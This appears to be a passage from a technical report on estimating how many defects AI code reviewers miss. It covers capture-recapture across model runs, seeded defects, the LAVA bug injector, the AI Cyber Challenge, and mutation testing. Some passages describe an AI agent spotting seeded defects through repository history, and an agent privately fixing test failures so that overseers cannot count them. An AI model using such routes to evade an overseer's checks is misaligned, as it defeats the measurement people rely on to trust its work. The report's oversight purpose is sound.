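Paina and colleagues tested whether a different model would make a better second reviewer than another run of the same one. They grouped the maintainers' bugs by how many of nine Luna runs had found each. The other models found 5% of the bugs that no Luna run had found and 87% of those that all nine had found. If those models had picked bugs at random within each type of bug, with the same overall recall, they would have found between 12% and 17% of the bugs in every group.

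This is strong dependence of the kind that makes estimates too low. Independent reviewers would find the same share of both groups.

The models also resemble one another in the kinds of bug they report. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons make up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing branches, where the code fails to handle one supported kind of input, make up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. All 14 configurations, from at least six companies, differed from the maintainers in the same direction on both kinds of bug.

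Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how much repeated reading gains when hidden tests settle which programs are defective. An Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote short Python functions, and 110 of them passed the tests it had seen but failed the hidden ones. An OpenAI model then read each function eight times. Pooling its readings raised recall to only about half of what independent readings with equal chances would have reached, and the five runs of Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, in PROBE fell short by a similar margin:

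| Pooled reviews | Recall of one | Recall of all together | Expected if independent, with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, eight readings | 10.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Paina and colleagues, five runs | 15.9% | 26.7% | 58% |

In Dong's study, adding readings from other model families raised recall further but also raised false alarms. Twenty readings by three families flagged 48.2% of the defective functions. They also flagged 36.0% of the correct ones, up from 16.0% with eight readings by the single model. Forty readings by six families still missed 32 of the 110 defective functions. Two AI raters judged that for 25 of these 32, the written specification did not settle what the function should return. A reviewer who has only the specification and the code can find such a defect only by guessing. These defects are close to the undetectable kind, which overlap between lists cannot reveal.

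Some repeated reviews hardly differ. One auditor in Dong's study ran with its output randomness set to zero, and its verdict varied between readings on only 3 of the 110 functions. Eight lists from such a reviewer provide little more information than one.

The same problem can arise even with the randomness left on. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), five configurations of Claude models each scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times. The answer key consisted of 44 findings by Snyk Code, a product of the company that ran the study, so the results measure agreement with that product, not accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched 25 findings in the key and reported all 25 in every run. From those lists, every estimator in the previous section would put the number of remaining findings at zero, although the configuration's average recall was 68%.

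The share of defects a model finds can also depend on how many the code contains. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested open models, now old, on files with known numbers of vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one and 39% in C files that contained nine. The models tended to stop after a few, which may also be why single sessions on whole projects found so little in PROBE. If every run stops after the same few conspicuous defects, the lists will overlap almost completely and the estimated total will barely exceed the number already reported.

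The best case for treating different models as independent comes from a software team that sent each code review to two to four models. In *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, Stone (2026) analysed 18 of these reviews, which used eight model versions from five providers. Of the 154 defects that people confirmed, 87 were each found by only one model. No version found more than about 64% of the defects in the code it reviewed. Stone infers that models from different providers have different blind spots.

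The study's data support its title better than they support that inference. The answer key is almost entirely the union of what the models found, so it omits defects that every model missed. Where two models reviewed a piece of code, any defect in the key that one missed is, by construction, one that the other found. Their misses would look disjoint even if the models had identical blind spots for all other defects. The maintainers' fixes in PROBE can expose shared misses because they do not depend on what the agents reported.

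Stone's counts nevertheless allow a rough estimate of what the panels missed. With 87 defects found by one model and 43 found by two, Chao's formula gives 87²/(2 × 43) = 88 undetected defects in addition to the 154 found. The correction for small panels reduces the 88 to between 44 (if every panel had two reviewers) and 66 (if every panel had four). The panels would then have found 70% to 78% of the defects. If the same defects are hard for different models, as they are in PROBE, the real share is lower.

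### Building dependence into the model

Log-linear models offer a way to allow for some of this. Suppose that reviewers A and B are two runs of one AI model and C is a reviewer of another sort. Each defect belongs to one of eight groups, according to which of the three found it, and the analyst can count seven of the groups. The model writes the logarithm of a group's expected size μ as a sum:

log μ = β₀ + β₁*a* + β₂*b* + β₃*c* + β₄*ab*.

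Here *a* is 1 for the groups of defects that A found and 0 for the others, and likewise for *b* and *c*. The last term is an interaction, and a positive β₄ means that A and B tend to find the same defects. For the defects that no reviewer found, *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, so the expected count is *e* to the power β₀. The analyst fits the coefficients to the seven observed counts, then uses β₀ to estimate the eighth.

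With this single interaction, the answer is the same as if A and B were one reviewer. Let *x* be the number of defects that only C found, *y* the number that A or B found but C did not, and *z* the number that C shares with A or B. The estimated number of missed defects is

*xy* / *z*.

For example, suppose a program has 100 defects. Two AI runs both find the same 40, each finds five more that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 50. The estimated total from their two lists is 45 × 45/40 = 50.6, implying that the runs together missed fewer than one defect. Now suppose C finds 40% of the defects, regardless of whether the AI runs found them. C then finds 20 of the 50 that the runs found and 20 of the 50 that they missed. The estimated number of defects missed by all three reviewers is now 20 × 30/20 = 30, which matches the true number.

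A more flexible version includes an interaction for every pair. Write *n* with a subscript for the number of defects that exactly those reviewers found. The estimate is then

*n*<sub>ABC</sub> *n*<sub>A</sub> *n*<sub>B</sub> *n*<sub>C</sub> / (*n*<sub>AB</sub> *n*<sub>AC</sub> *n*<sub>BC</sub>).

In the example this is 16 × 3 × 3 × 20/(24 × 2 × 2), which is again 30, but the estimate now depends on some very small counts. If run B had also found one of the two defects that only A and C found, the estimate would jump to 64, while the simpler model would still give 30. The flexible model also fits seven coefficients to the seven observed counts, so the data can't determine an eighth, for a three-way interaction. Analysts set that coefficient to zero, which is the untestable assumption about three lists from the previous section.

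A third reviewer also doesn't help if it has the same blind spots as the first two. Suppose C finds 32 of the 50 defects that the AI runs found but only 8 of the 50 that they missed, so that it still finds 40 in all. The single-interaction model then estimates that 8 × 18/32 = 4.5 defects were missed by all three reviewers, when the true number is 42. The interaction between A and B accounts for the dependence between the two AI runs, but not for the dependence between them and C.

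Another way to make the runs differ is to give each one a different task. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reports that Daishiro Hirashima's preprint on a method called VSAT does this for AI security audits of web applications. VSAT treats each of several audit "lenses", or perspectives, as a separate capture and estimates how complete the audit is. Lenses that each concentrate on one kind of vulnerability would share few findings, which would raise the estimated number of vulnerabilities, while the underlying model's blind spots would lower it. The net error could be in either direction, so the estimate would need checking against applications with known vulnerabilities. Theodoro also mentions a project that used several AI judges to count wrongly labelled data. Its intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a plain count.

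### Matching and false findings

Two people with half a dozen findings each can match their lists by eye, but the ten Luna runs in PROBE produced 27,737 findings, so the matching was automated. A program first compared pairs of findings on six measures of similarity, such as overlapping lines and shared identifiers, and discarded the pairs that failed on all six. A language model then judged whether fixing the cause of one finding in each remaining pair would also fix the other. To merge the ten runs, it judged 180,287 pairs at a cost of $1,007, nearly seven times the cost of the reviews. Merging also removed duplicates within each run, about 5% of its findings, which would have lengthened each list without increasing the overlap in the same proportion.

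On pairs labelled by experts, this matcher found about 98% of the true matches, and about 99% of the pairs it matched were correct. A weaker matcher would have distorted the estimate badly. If it had missed 10% of the true matches, the two-run estimate of remaining findings would have risen from about 860 to about 1,230.

The matching rule can also affect how repeatable AI reviews appear. In Tal and colleagues' main result, 134 of 158 findings that matched the answer key recurred in all five runs, while 80 of 161 other findings appeared in only one. But a finding matched the key if it named the right type of vulnerability. Two of the other findings counted as the same only if they also gave the same file and line. A model that reported one problem at line 40 in the first run and line 42 in the second would appear to have made two separate findings, neither of them repeated. This difference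 in matching rules probably explains some of the contrast between the two groups.

As the previous section showed, false findings that appear on only one list inflate the estimate because they look like evidence of a large unseen population. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem when a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that never appears in another sample.

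The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let π₁ and π₂ be the precision of the two lists, the share of their findings that are real, and suppose that no false finding appears on both. A list with *r* real findings then has *r*/π findings in all, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is too large by the factor

1 / (π₁π₂).

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the case where one list is perfect. The paper examines the large computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis released in November 2026 and counts how often one file uses something that another file defines. The compiled proof supplied a complete list of these uses, and a text search supplied the second list. A crude search with a precision of 81.8% gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number, and a better search with a precision of 87.4% gave an estimate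 1.14 times the true number. Algebraically, these ratios must be the reciprocals of the two precisions. The better search also found almost three times as large a share of the uses, but this did not affect the estimate because recall cancels out of the formula.

AI reviewers' findings can't be checked against a perfect list of defects, and their precision varies by model. The panel of AI judges in PROBE examined 100 findings from each of nine models. Of the findings on which it reached a verdict, it confirmed 89% for Luna and 64% for Claude Sonnet 5. If no false finding appeared in both runs, false findings would inflate the two-run estimate by a factor of 1.26 for Luna and 2.4 for Sonnet. The panel was also somewhat lenient. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and in all nine cases where both reached a verdict and disagreed, the panel had accepted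 a finding that the researcher rejected.

This bias is the opposite of the one from heterogeneity, and the two can cancel. In the earlier example of a program with 50 easy and 50 hard defects, two reviewers find 45 each and share 32.5 on average, which gives an estimate of 62. If each list also contains 12 false findings, all different, the estimate becomes 57 × 57/32.5 = 100, the true number. But the lists now hold 81.5 distinct findings, so the overseer would conclude that 18.5 defects remain when 42.5 do. Checking the findings and deleting the false ones would move the estimated total back to 62, further from the truth. Deleting them is still right, because the estimate matched the true number only by accident.

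AI models repeat some of their mistakes, which further complicates capture-recapture. One application in Tal and colleagues' benchmark had a function that looked like a database query but only printed its input. All 25 model runs reported an SQL injection in that function, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a query, although no query ever ran. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that was missing from the answer key but was probably real. Agreement among the runs therefore could not distinguish the false report from the probably real one.

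A false finding on both lists lowers the estimated number of missed defects, because it enlarges the overlap without changing the number of unshared findings. In the earlier module example, the two lists had 25 and 20 defects, with 10 in common, and the estimate was 15 missed. If both reviewers also reported the same five false findings, the estimate would fall to 10. False findings can therefore raise or lower an estimate, depending on how often both reviewers report them.

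Keeping only the findings that several runs agree on removes many one-off errors. In PROBE, the findings that all ten Luna runs reported matched a maintainer's fix 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for a single run. But this rule undermines capture-recapture, because most of the information about how many defects no run found comes from the findings that only one run reported, and the rule discards the real ones along with the false ones.

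### A trial with a known total

Theodoro tested the same statistics on a problem with a known answer, estimating how many of an AI agent's actions its logs failed to record. In the main experiment, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per trial. A separate ledger kept the true count, which was withheld from the estimator. Two telemetry logs recorded actions as they happened. Partway through each trial, the experimenter shut down the components that relayed both logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so both lost records from the same period. A third record came from the final state of the system, which shows what an action changed unless a later action overwrote it.

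The estimator was the log-linear model with one interaction, between the two telemetry logs. It was evaluated in 277 trials:

| Records and method | 95% intervals containing the true count |
|---|---|
| Telemetry and final state, log-linear | 269 of 277 |
| Telemetry and final state, Chapman's formula | 250 of 277 |
| The two telemetry logs only, Chapman's formula | 10 of 277 |

The log-linear estimate was typically off by about four actions. Chapman's formula was equally accurate on the same records, but its intervals were narrower and so missed the true count more often. The log-linear intervals allowed for records being lost in blocks. With telemetry alone, the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, because both logs lost records in the same outage and their remaining records matched.

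Of the 300 planned trials, 23 broke rules about timing and integrity that Theodoro had set in advance, mostly because the laptop running them slept or was short of power. Counting all 23 as failures gives 269 of 300, which is no longer clearly above the study's 90% standard but is still far above 10 of 277.

Earlier experiments in the same study simulated missing records by removing them from complete logs, and they show that the method fails easily. When the analysis matched records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier, interval coverage fell from 95% to 89% in one setting and to 40% in another. Duplicating one record in twenty in all three logs reduced coverage to 9%, and forging one in twenty reduced it to zero. In another test, the logs lost records 20% more often for actions that could not be seen in the final state than for other actions. Coverage fell to 19%, while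 the intervals barely widened. The estimate did not reveal any of these failures, so Theodoro recommends examining the design of the logging system to check whether the method's conditions hold.

The lessons about matching and false records apply directly to code review. A forged record corresponds to a false finding, and a duplicate record corresponds to a defect that one reviewer reported twice. The two telemetry logs correspond to two runs of one model, and agreement between those runs is weak evidence about what they both missed.

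The success with the final state is harder to reproduce because it depended on the outages being unrelated to what the agent was doing. The method needs the final state to show equal shares of the actions that both telemetry logs lost and of the other actions, and those shares were 59.6% and 60.4%. The comparable figures for AI reviewers in PROBE were the 5% and 87% at the two extremes. A reviewer misses a defect because of some property of the defect, and that property often makes it hard for the next reviewer to find too.

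A better second list for code would come from a reviewer that finds defects in some way other than reading. In PROBE, 10.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed showed up only in a particular environment, such as one operating system or library version, compared with 4.7% of the agents' findings. Another 3.8% of the fixed bugs needed a person to look at the output or work through the interface, compared with 0.7% of the agents' findings. These differences suggest that running the software on many platforms, or having people use it, would catch some defects that AI readers overlook. AI readers and these other checks could still both miss a defect with a very rare trigger, and the overlap would again be misleading. To learn how strongly two particular reviewers depend on each other, an overseer has to try them on code whose defects are already known.

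## Planting known defects to measure the reviewer

An overseer can measure a reviewer's recall by inserting known ("seeded") defects into the code and counting how many the reviewer reports. In 1972, Mills proposed using that recall to estimate how many of the program's own ("native") defects the reviewer missed.

### Mills's estimate

Suppose the overseer inserts *S* = 40 seeded defects into a program. The reviewer, who does not know about them, reports 54 real defects. The overseer compares these with the list of insertions and finds that *s* = 30 are seeded and *n* = 24 are native. The reviewer therefore found 75% of the seeded defects. If the reviewer also found 75% of the native ones, then 24 is three quarters of the native total, and the total is 32. In symbols,

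*N̂* = *nS* / *s*,

and the reviewer missed eight native defects.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate with the overseer's list as the first sample. The overseer knows everything on that list is real, so only false findings among the reviewer's other reports can inflate the estimate.

With *p* as the reviewer's recall, the standard error of the estimate is roughly the square root of

*N*(1 − *p*)/*p* + *N*²(1 − *p*)/(*Sp*).

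In the example, the standard error is 4.4, which gives a 95% interval of 23 to 41 native defects, or 0 to 17 missed by the reviewer. The first term comes from chance in how many native defects the reviewer finds, and the second from chance in how many seeded defects the reviewer finds. Adding seeded defects reduces only the second term, so even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 3.3. With ten seeded defects, the standard error would be 6.7.

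A larger error arises if native defects are harder to find than seeded ones. Let *r* be the reviewer's recall on native defects divided by the recall on seeded defects. The native total is then *nS*/(*rs*):

| *r* | Native total | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 128 | 104 |

If native defects are half as detectable as seeded ones, the reviewer has missed 40, five times as many as Mills's formula implies. All four rows fit the same counts (30 of 40 seeded, 24 native), so *r* cannot be determined from the review alone. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) advises against placing much confidence in such an estimate, but still rates it better than a guess.

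An advantage of seeding over capture-recapture is that the overseer can choose hard defects. In the earlier program, a reviewer had an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy defects and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones, and the overlap between two reviewers gave an estimate of 62 defects. One reviewer finds 45 of the 100 defects on average. If the overseer seeds 20 easy and 20 hard defects, the reviewer finds 16 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones, and Mills's estimate is 45 × 40/18 = 100, the true number. The estimate can therefore be accurate even when defects differ in difficulty, as long as the seeded defects have the same mix of difficulty as the native ones. If all 40 seeded defects were easy, the estimate would be only 56.

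If the mix is unknown, the overseer can apply the formula to each class separately and add the results. This requires sorting the native findings by difficulty, and the estimate for the hard class will be based on only a few findings.

### Whether seeded defects are as hard to find as real ones

An early experiment tested the assumption that seeded and native errors are roughly comparable, using 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions of these programs, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports that both seeded and native errors could be arbitrarily hard to locate, which supports the assumption. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to locate, and seeded errors occasionally corrected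 native ones.

These results concern testing, and an error that rarely makes a program fail may still be obvious to somebody reading the code. LAVA, a tool that inserts bugs into C programs automatically, shows how far the two kinds of difficulty can diverge. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA*, describe how it works:

1. Run the program on a sample input and look for input bytes that the program copies but hardly uses, so that changing them would not change the program's path.
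2. Choose a later point in the run where the program reads or writes memory.
3. Add code there that shifts the memory address if those bytes equal one particular value.

LAVA inserts bugs that make a program write outside its permitted memory when the input contains a specific value. The program otherwise behaves normally. LAVA can insert such a bug into a 13,000-line program and produce an input that triggers it in about 15 seconds. In the published example, the value is a four-byte number that spells "lava" in ASCII.

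The same planted defect can be nearly impossible or fairly easy to find, depending on the reviewer and on how the defect's trigger is checked. To trigger a LAVA bug, a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs in search of crashes, would have to guess one value out of 4.3 billion. CIO Dive reported that bug-finding tools detected about 2% of LAVA's bugs in early tests. Someone reading the code, however, would probably notice a memory address that depends on an unexplained constant. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues point out that checking the trigger one byte at a time would let some fuzzers guess each byte separately, which takes about a thousand attempts.

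The main critique came from a group that included some of LAVA's makers. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with injected bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found injected bugs but none of the 50 real, previously reported bugs also in the programs. When no native bugs are found (*n* = 0), Mills's formula gives an estimate of zero native bugs in total, however many injected bugs the fuzzers find. Bundt and colleagues concluded that newer injection tools produced harder bugs than older ones did, but that real bugs were still much harder to find.

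### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public trial with both seeded and native defects was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' AI systems searched modified copies of open-source projects for vulnerabilities, without human help. The organisers had inserted 63. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of these, or 86%, plus 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had inserted. Mills's estimate is then

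18 × 63/54 = 21,

so the systems together missed three real vulnerabilities.

That would be correct if the seven systems were as likely to find a real vulnerability as an inserted one. Even then, it would cover only vulnerabilities that the competition's harnesses could trigger, because the systems had to demonstrate each vulnerability through a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to part of a project.

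The inserted vulnerabilities were probably easier to find than the real ones. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary fuzzer on the inserted vulnerabilities under laboratory conditions, and it found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C. The organisers had made the inserted vulnerabilities in several C projects easy to find so that they could test how well the systems repaired vulnerabilities and recognised duplicates. Many of the projects had already been through OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source software, so the real vulnerabilities that remained were presumably ones that fuzzing tends to miss.

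The inserted and real vulnerabilities also differed in kind. The inserted Java vulnerabilities included path traversals, which let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, and command injections. Of the 15 real Java vulnerabilities that Zhang and colleagues list, 14 made the program overflow its stack or run out of memory. None of the 15 was a path traversal or a command injection, so a separate Mills estimate for those types would be zero, which is hard to believe.

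Counts of the real vulnerabilities vary by source. DARPA reported 18, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, more than the estimated total of 21. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 candidates, but that some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. According to Apache POI's documentation, for example, users should expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document. With *n* = 27, Mills's estimate would be 31.5.

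The result from the semifinal a year earlier is even less plausible. DARPA (2024) reported that entrants found 22 inserted vulnerabilities, 37% of the total, and one real vulnerability, in the database SQLite3. Dividing one by 0.37 gives an estimate of only 2.7 real vulnerabilities in a set of projects that included the Linux kernel.

Still, 86% is a useful measure of how well the seven systems could jointly find that kind of defect, though it isn't an estimate of how many real vulnerabilities remain in the projects.

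### AI reviewers on inserted defects

Measurements of individual AI reviewers differ greatly depending on whether somebody inserted the defects or took them from a project's history. The highest figures come from inserted defects in short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six current models matched pairs of Python and Java programs, one correct and one with a bug. The reviewers saw the written requirement and had to decide whether the program met it. In one condition they gave only a verdict, and in another they also explained any problem and proposed a fix:

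| | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs accepted | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.7% | 5.9% |

When the reviewers correctly rejected a program in the second condition, 99.5% of their explanations identified the inserted bug, according to AI judges. Their recall on these bugs was therefore close to 99%.

The second row depends on which programs were correct. Under the benchmarks' original labels and scoring, the reviewers appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs when they also had to explain and fix. Some of those labels were wrong, partly because one benchmark's checking code had never run its tests. Farrag corrected the labels with stronger tests, but a further 79 programs that passed this audit turned out to have defects. Many of the apparent false alarms were therefore native defects that nobody had known about. Any seeding exercise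 can miscount native defects in the same way if the overseer treats every finding that matches no seeded defect as a false alarm.

Farrag also cites *RTLReview-Bench*, a benchmark of hardware designs in which eleven of twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A reviewer judged by recall alone can therefore look excellent even if it rejects more than half of all correct code.

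Inserted defects have also been used to train reviewers. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, on examples made by contractors. The contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just discovered it. CriticGPT has long been superseded, but any reviewer trained this way may have learned what inserted bugs look like, in which case seeding would overestimate its recall on native bugs.

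### AI reviewers on historical defects

Historical defects, which developers made by accident and somebody later found, are more realistic than synthetic ones but scarcer. Leek (2016), one of LAVA's makers, ranked accidental bugs highest for realism and lowest for quantity, with fully synthetic bugs the reverse.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark of 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the pull request was merged. The other half had got past review, and the researchers traced each one from its later fix back to the pull request that introduced it. An AI agent reviewed the original pull request without being told that it contained a bug. The researchers deleted the project's later history and restricted the agent's internet access. The agent ranked its findings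 by severity, and the bug counted as found if it was among the top five.

The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The gap is another sign of dependence between reviewers, here between people and an AI model. The 64.2% figure is the better guide to what an AI reviewer would add after a human review, though it covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

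Agents did up to 25.5% worse on another 800 tasks from proprietary projects at a large company. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that require knowledge of the wider project. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes in training, but they certainly had not seen the proprietary code.

The choice of known defects can matter more than any refinement of the formula. Suppose an AI reviewer reports 24 real native defects in a program, as in the first example. The number it missed depends on which recall the overseer assumes:

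| Known defects used to measure recall | Recall | Implied number missed |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted in short programs (Farrag) | 99% | 0.2 |
| Caught by human reviewers (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 6 |
| Missed by human reviewers (Yang and colleagues) | 64.2% | 13 |

At PROBE's best whole-project recall of 20.8%, the number would be 91. These studies used different models and rules, so the defects alone do not explain the gaps. Yang and colleagues found that, even within one benchmark, recall was lower for larger pull requests and for bugs that required the agent to connect distant parts of the code.

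A recall figure also goes out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs in a set of open-source tasks, and five months later Opus 5 found 71.9% on the same tasks. An overseer who kept using the older figure would estimate 26 missed defects instead of nine.

### When seeding changes the review

All of this assumes that inserting defects leaves the reviewer's detection probability unchanged. The drop in recall that *Beyond Single Bugs* found in files with more inserted vulnerabilities gives reason to doubt it. The results for Llama-3.3-70B, the best model overall, on C files were:

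| Vulnerabilities in the file | Recall | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 62.2% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 54.3% | 2.7 |
| 9 | 46.4% | 4.2 |

The model found more vulnerabilities when there were more to find, but a smaller share of them. Suppose a file has one native defect and the overseer adds eight seeded ones. The measured recall will be about 46%, although the model would have had a 94% chance of finding the native defect in the original file. Seeding roughly halves the recall it was meant to measure and makes the model less likely to report the native defect.

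Mills's ratio still works if the added defects make native and seeded ones harder to find to the same degree. It fails if the reviewer reports the most conspicuous defects first and then stops. Suppose a program has ten native defects, and a reviewer that stops after ten findings would have reported them all. The overseer seeds ten conspicuous ones, and the reviewer reports eight of those and two native defects. Mills's estimate of the native total is then 2 × 10/8 = 2.5.

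The evidence for this effect is mixed. In Python files, Llama's recall rose from 51.1% with one vulnerability to 59.4% with nine. An AI model had inserted the vulnerabilities, and if it sometimes inserted fewer than requested, measured recall would fall as the requested number rose, even if the reviewer performed no worse. Newer models may also be more persistent. But an overseer can easily avoid the problem when the reviewer is an AI model, because a fresh session has no memory of the last one. The model reviews the original code once to find native defects, then reviews 40 copies, each with a single seeded defect, to measure recall. The Pascal experiment also used one seeded error per version. Repeating the reviews would show how detection probability varies between seeded defects, which a single heavily seeded copy cannot show.

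### Inserting the defects and taking them out again

The person or tool that inserts the defects should be separate from the author and the reviewer. People tend to insert mistakes they can easily imagine, and an AI model might favour mistakes it can recognise. That is not inevitable. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, the model that inserted the vulnerabilities was the worst of the five models at finding them in C. Tools can also make small changes automatically, as in mutation testing, and an adversarial team can write defects meant to evade the reviewer.

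The project's own history is a good source of ordinary mistakes. The overseer can undo an old bug fix, which restores a defect that a real developer made. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build benchmarks from their own repositories. If the fix is public, though, the reviewing model may have seen it in training. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge dealt with this by writing most of their vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on old ones.

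Each seeded defect, whatever its source, needs a test that passes on the original code and fails on the seeded copy. Otherwise, an insertion that doesn't change the code's behavior would count as a miss and make the reviewer's recall look too low.

The reviewer must not know which defects are seeded. In *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013), as in Mills's proposal, the overseer does not tell the testers that any defects are seeded. An AI agent with access to the repository could still identify them by comparing the code with an earlier commit or a public copy, so the overseer has to remove the relevant history and block internet access, as Yang and colleagues did. The inserted code can also contain clues that it was seeded. For example, some of the backdoors in the AI Cyber Challenge contained the word "flag", a convention from hacking contests. One check is to show a different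 model a mixture of seeded and native defects and ask it to tell them apart. If it does better than chance, the reviewer may also be able to tell them apart.

The safest way to seed defects is to insert them only into a separate copy of the code, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did. An overseer can then delete the copy after the review and apply only the repairs for native defects to the original. The overseer needs to confirm each native defect on the original first, because a seeded defect can interact with the code around it. In pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, one inserted vulnerability made the program time out so often that it kept the systems from reaching two others, and a native defect behind it would have been just as hard to reach.

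## Mutation testing: measuring what the tests would miss

Mutation testing measures a program's tests by seeding defects automatically. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The share of mutants that make at least one test fail indicates how closely the tests check what the program does. Seeding defects to measure a human or AI reviewer is laborious, because somebody has to match the reviewer's findings to the seeded defects and weed out the false ones. A test either passes or fails on a mutant, so a computer can try thousands of mutants without anybody judging the results.

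Agents now write tests as well as code, and a test suite can pass while checking very little. The usual measure of a suite is coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. But a test can run a line without checking what it computed.

### From mutants to a score

The tool makes its changes by applying mutation operators, which are rules such as "replace < with <=" or "delete a statement". The course notes *Lecture 2* illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If *a* < *b* it returns *a*, and otherwise it returns *b*. One test checks that the smaller of 1 and 2 is 1:

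| Mutant | Result for *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *a* < *b* becomes *a* > *b* | 2 | killed |
| the comparison disappears, leaving "return *b*" | 2 | killed |
| *a* < *b* becomes *a* <= *b* | 1 | survives |

A test kills a mutant by failing on it. The second mutant would have survived a different test, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, because *b* is then the right answer. No test could kill the third mutant, because it differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then either one is correct. A mutant that behaves exactly like the original program on every input is called an equivalent mutant.

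The mutation score leaves equivalent mutants out:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Suppose a tool makes 200 mutants, of which 20 are equivalent, and the tests kill 144. The score is 144/180 = 0.80. The tests miss the other 36 mutants, and a developer can write new tests to catch them.

In practice, the tester sees 56 survivors and does not know that 20 of them are equivalent. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, and inspecting survivors by hand is slow. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad et al., 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. Across that range, the score in this example could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.90.

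### Why the score is not a count of remaining defects

The 36 surviving mutants are faults that the tests would miss if somebody made them, though perhaps nobody has. The same tests could score 0.80 on a program with no defects or on one with fifty, so the score doesn't mean that they have caught 80% of the program's defects.

Estimating the number of residual defects from the score requires a count of the real defects the tests have found and the assumption that the tests detect real defects at the same rate as mutants. Suppose the tests exposed 12 real defects during development, and the developers repaired them all. If those 12 were 80% of the total, the total was 15 and three remain. This is Mills's estimate with mutants as the seeded defects, and it is also too low if real defects are harder to detect than seeded ones. If the tests detect real defects at half the rate, 40%, the total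 was 30 and 18 remain.

The count of 12 is hard to obtain. Developers often write a test after a user has reported a bug, so that bug should not be counted as found by the test. An agent may also run its tests privately, fix whatever fails and deliver code that passes every test. The overseer then doesn't know how many defects the tests found, and entering zero in the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining defects, whatever the mutation score.

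Another way to estimate the remaining defects is to start from past experience. If changes of this size usually contain ten defects before testing, a detection rate of 80% would leave two. This method uses an assumed defect rate instead of the count of defects found, but it still assumes that real defects are as easy to detect as mutants.

### Two hypotheses about real defects

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave the classic justification for that assumption in 1978 with two hypotheses. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a faulty program differs from a correct one by a few small errors. It assumes the author is trying to write a correct program, so it does not cover a saboteur. The coupling effect is that tests sensitive enough to catch all the simple errors in a program will also catch more complex ones. Together, the two hypotheses would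 explain why small artificial changes can stand in for real mistakes.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues tested the coupling effect on 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they built two test suites, identical except that one included a test that exposed the fault. If that test also killed mutants the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. Common mutation operators produced coupled mutants for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger operators.

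The remaining 17% of the faults were not coupled to any mutants, which Just and colleagues treat as an inherent limit of the method. A team could kill every mutant and still not write the test that exposes such a fault. Somebody had already noticed all 357 faults, and a test could reproduce each one, so faults that nobody has found may be coupled less often.

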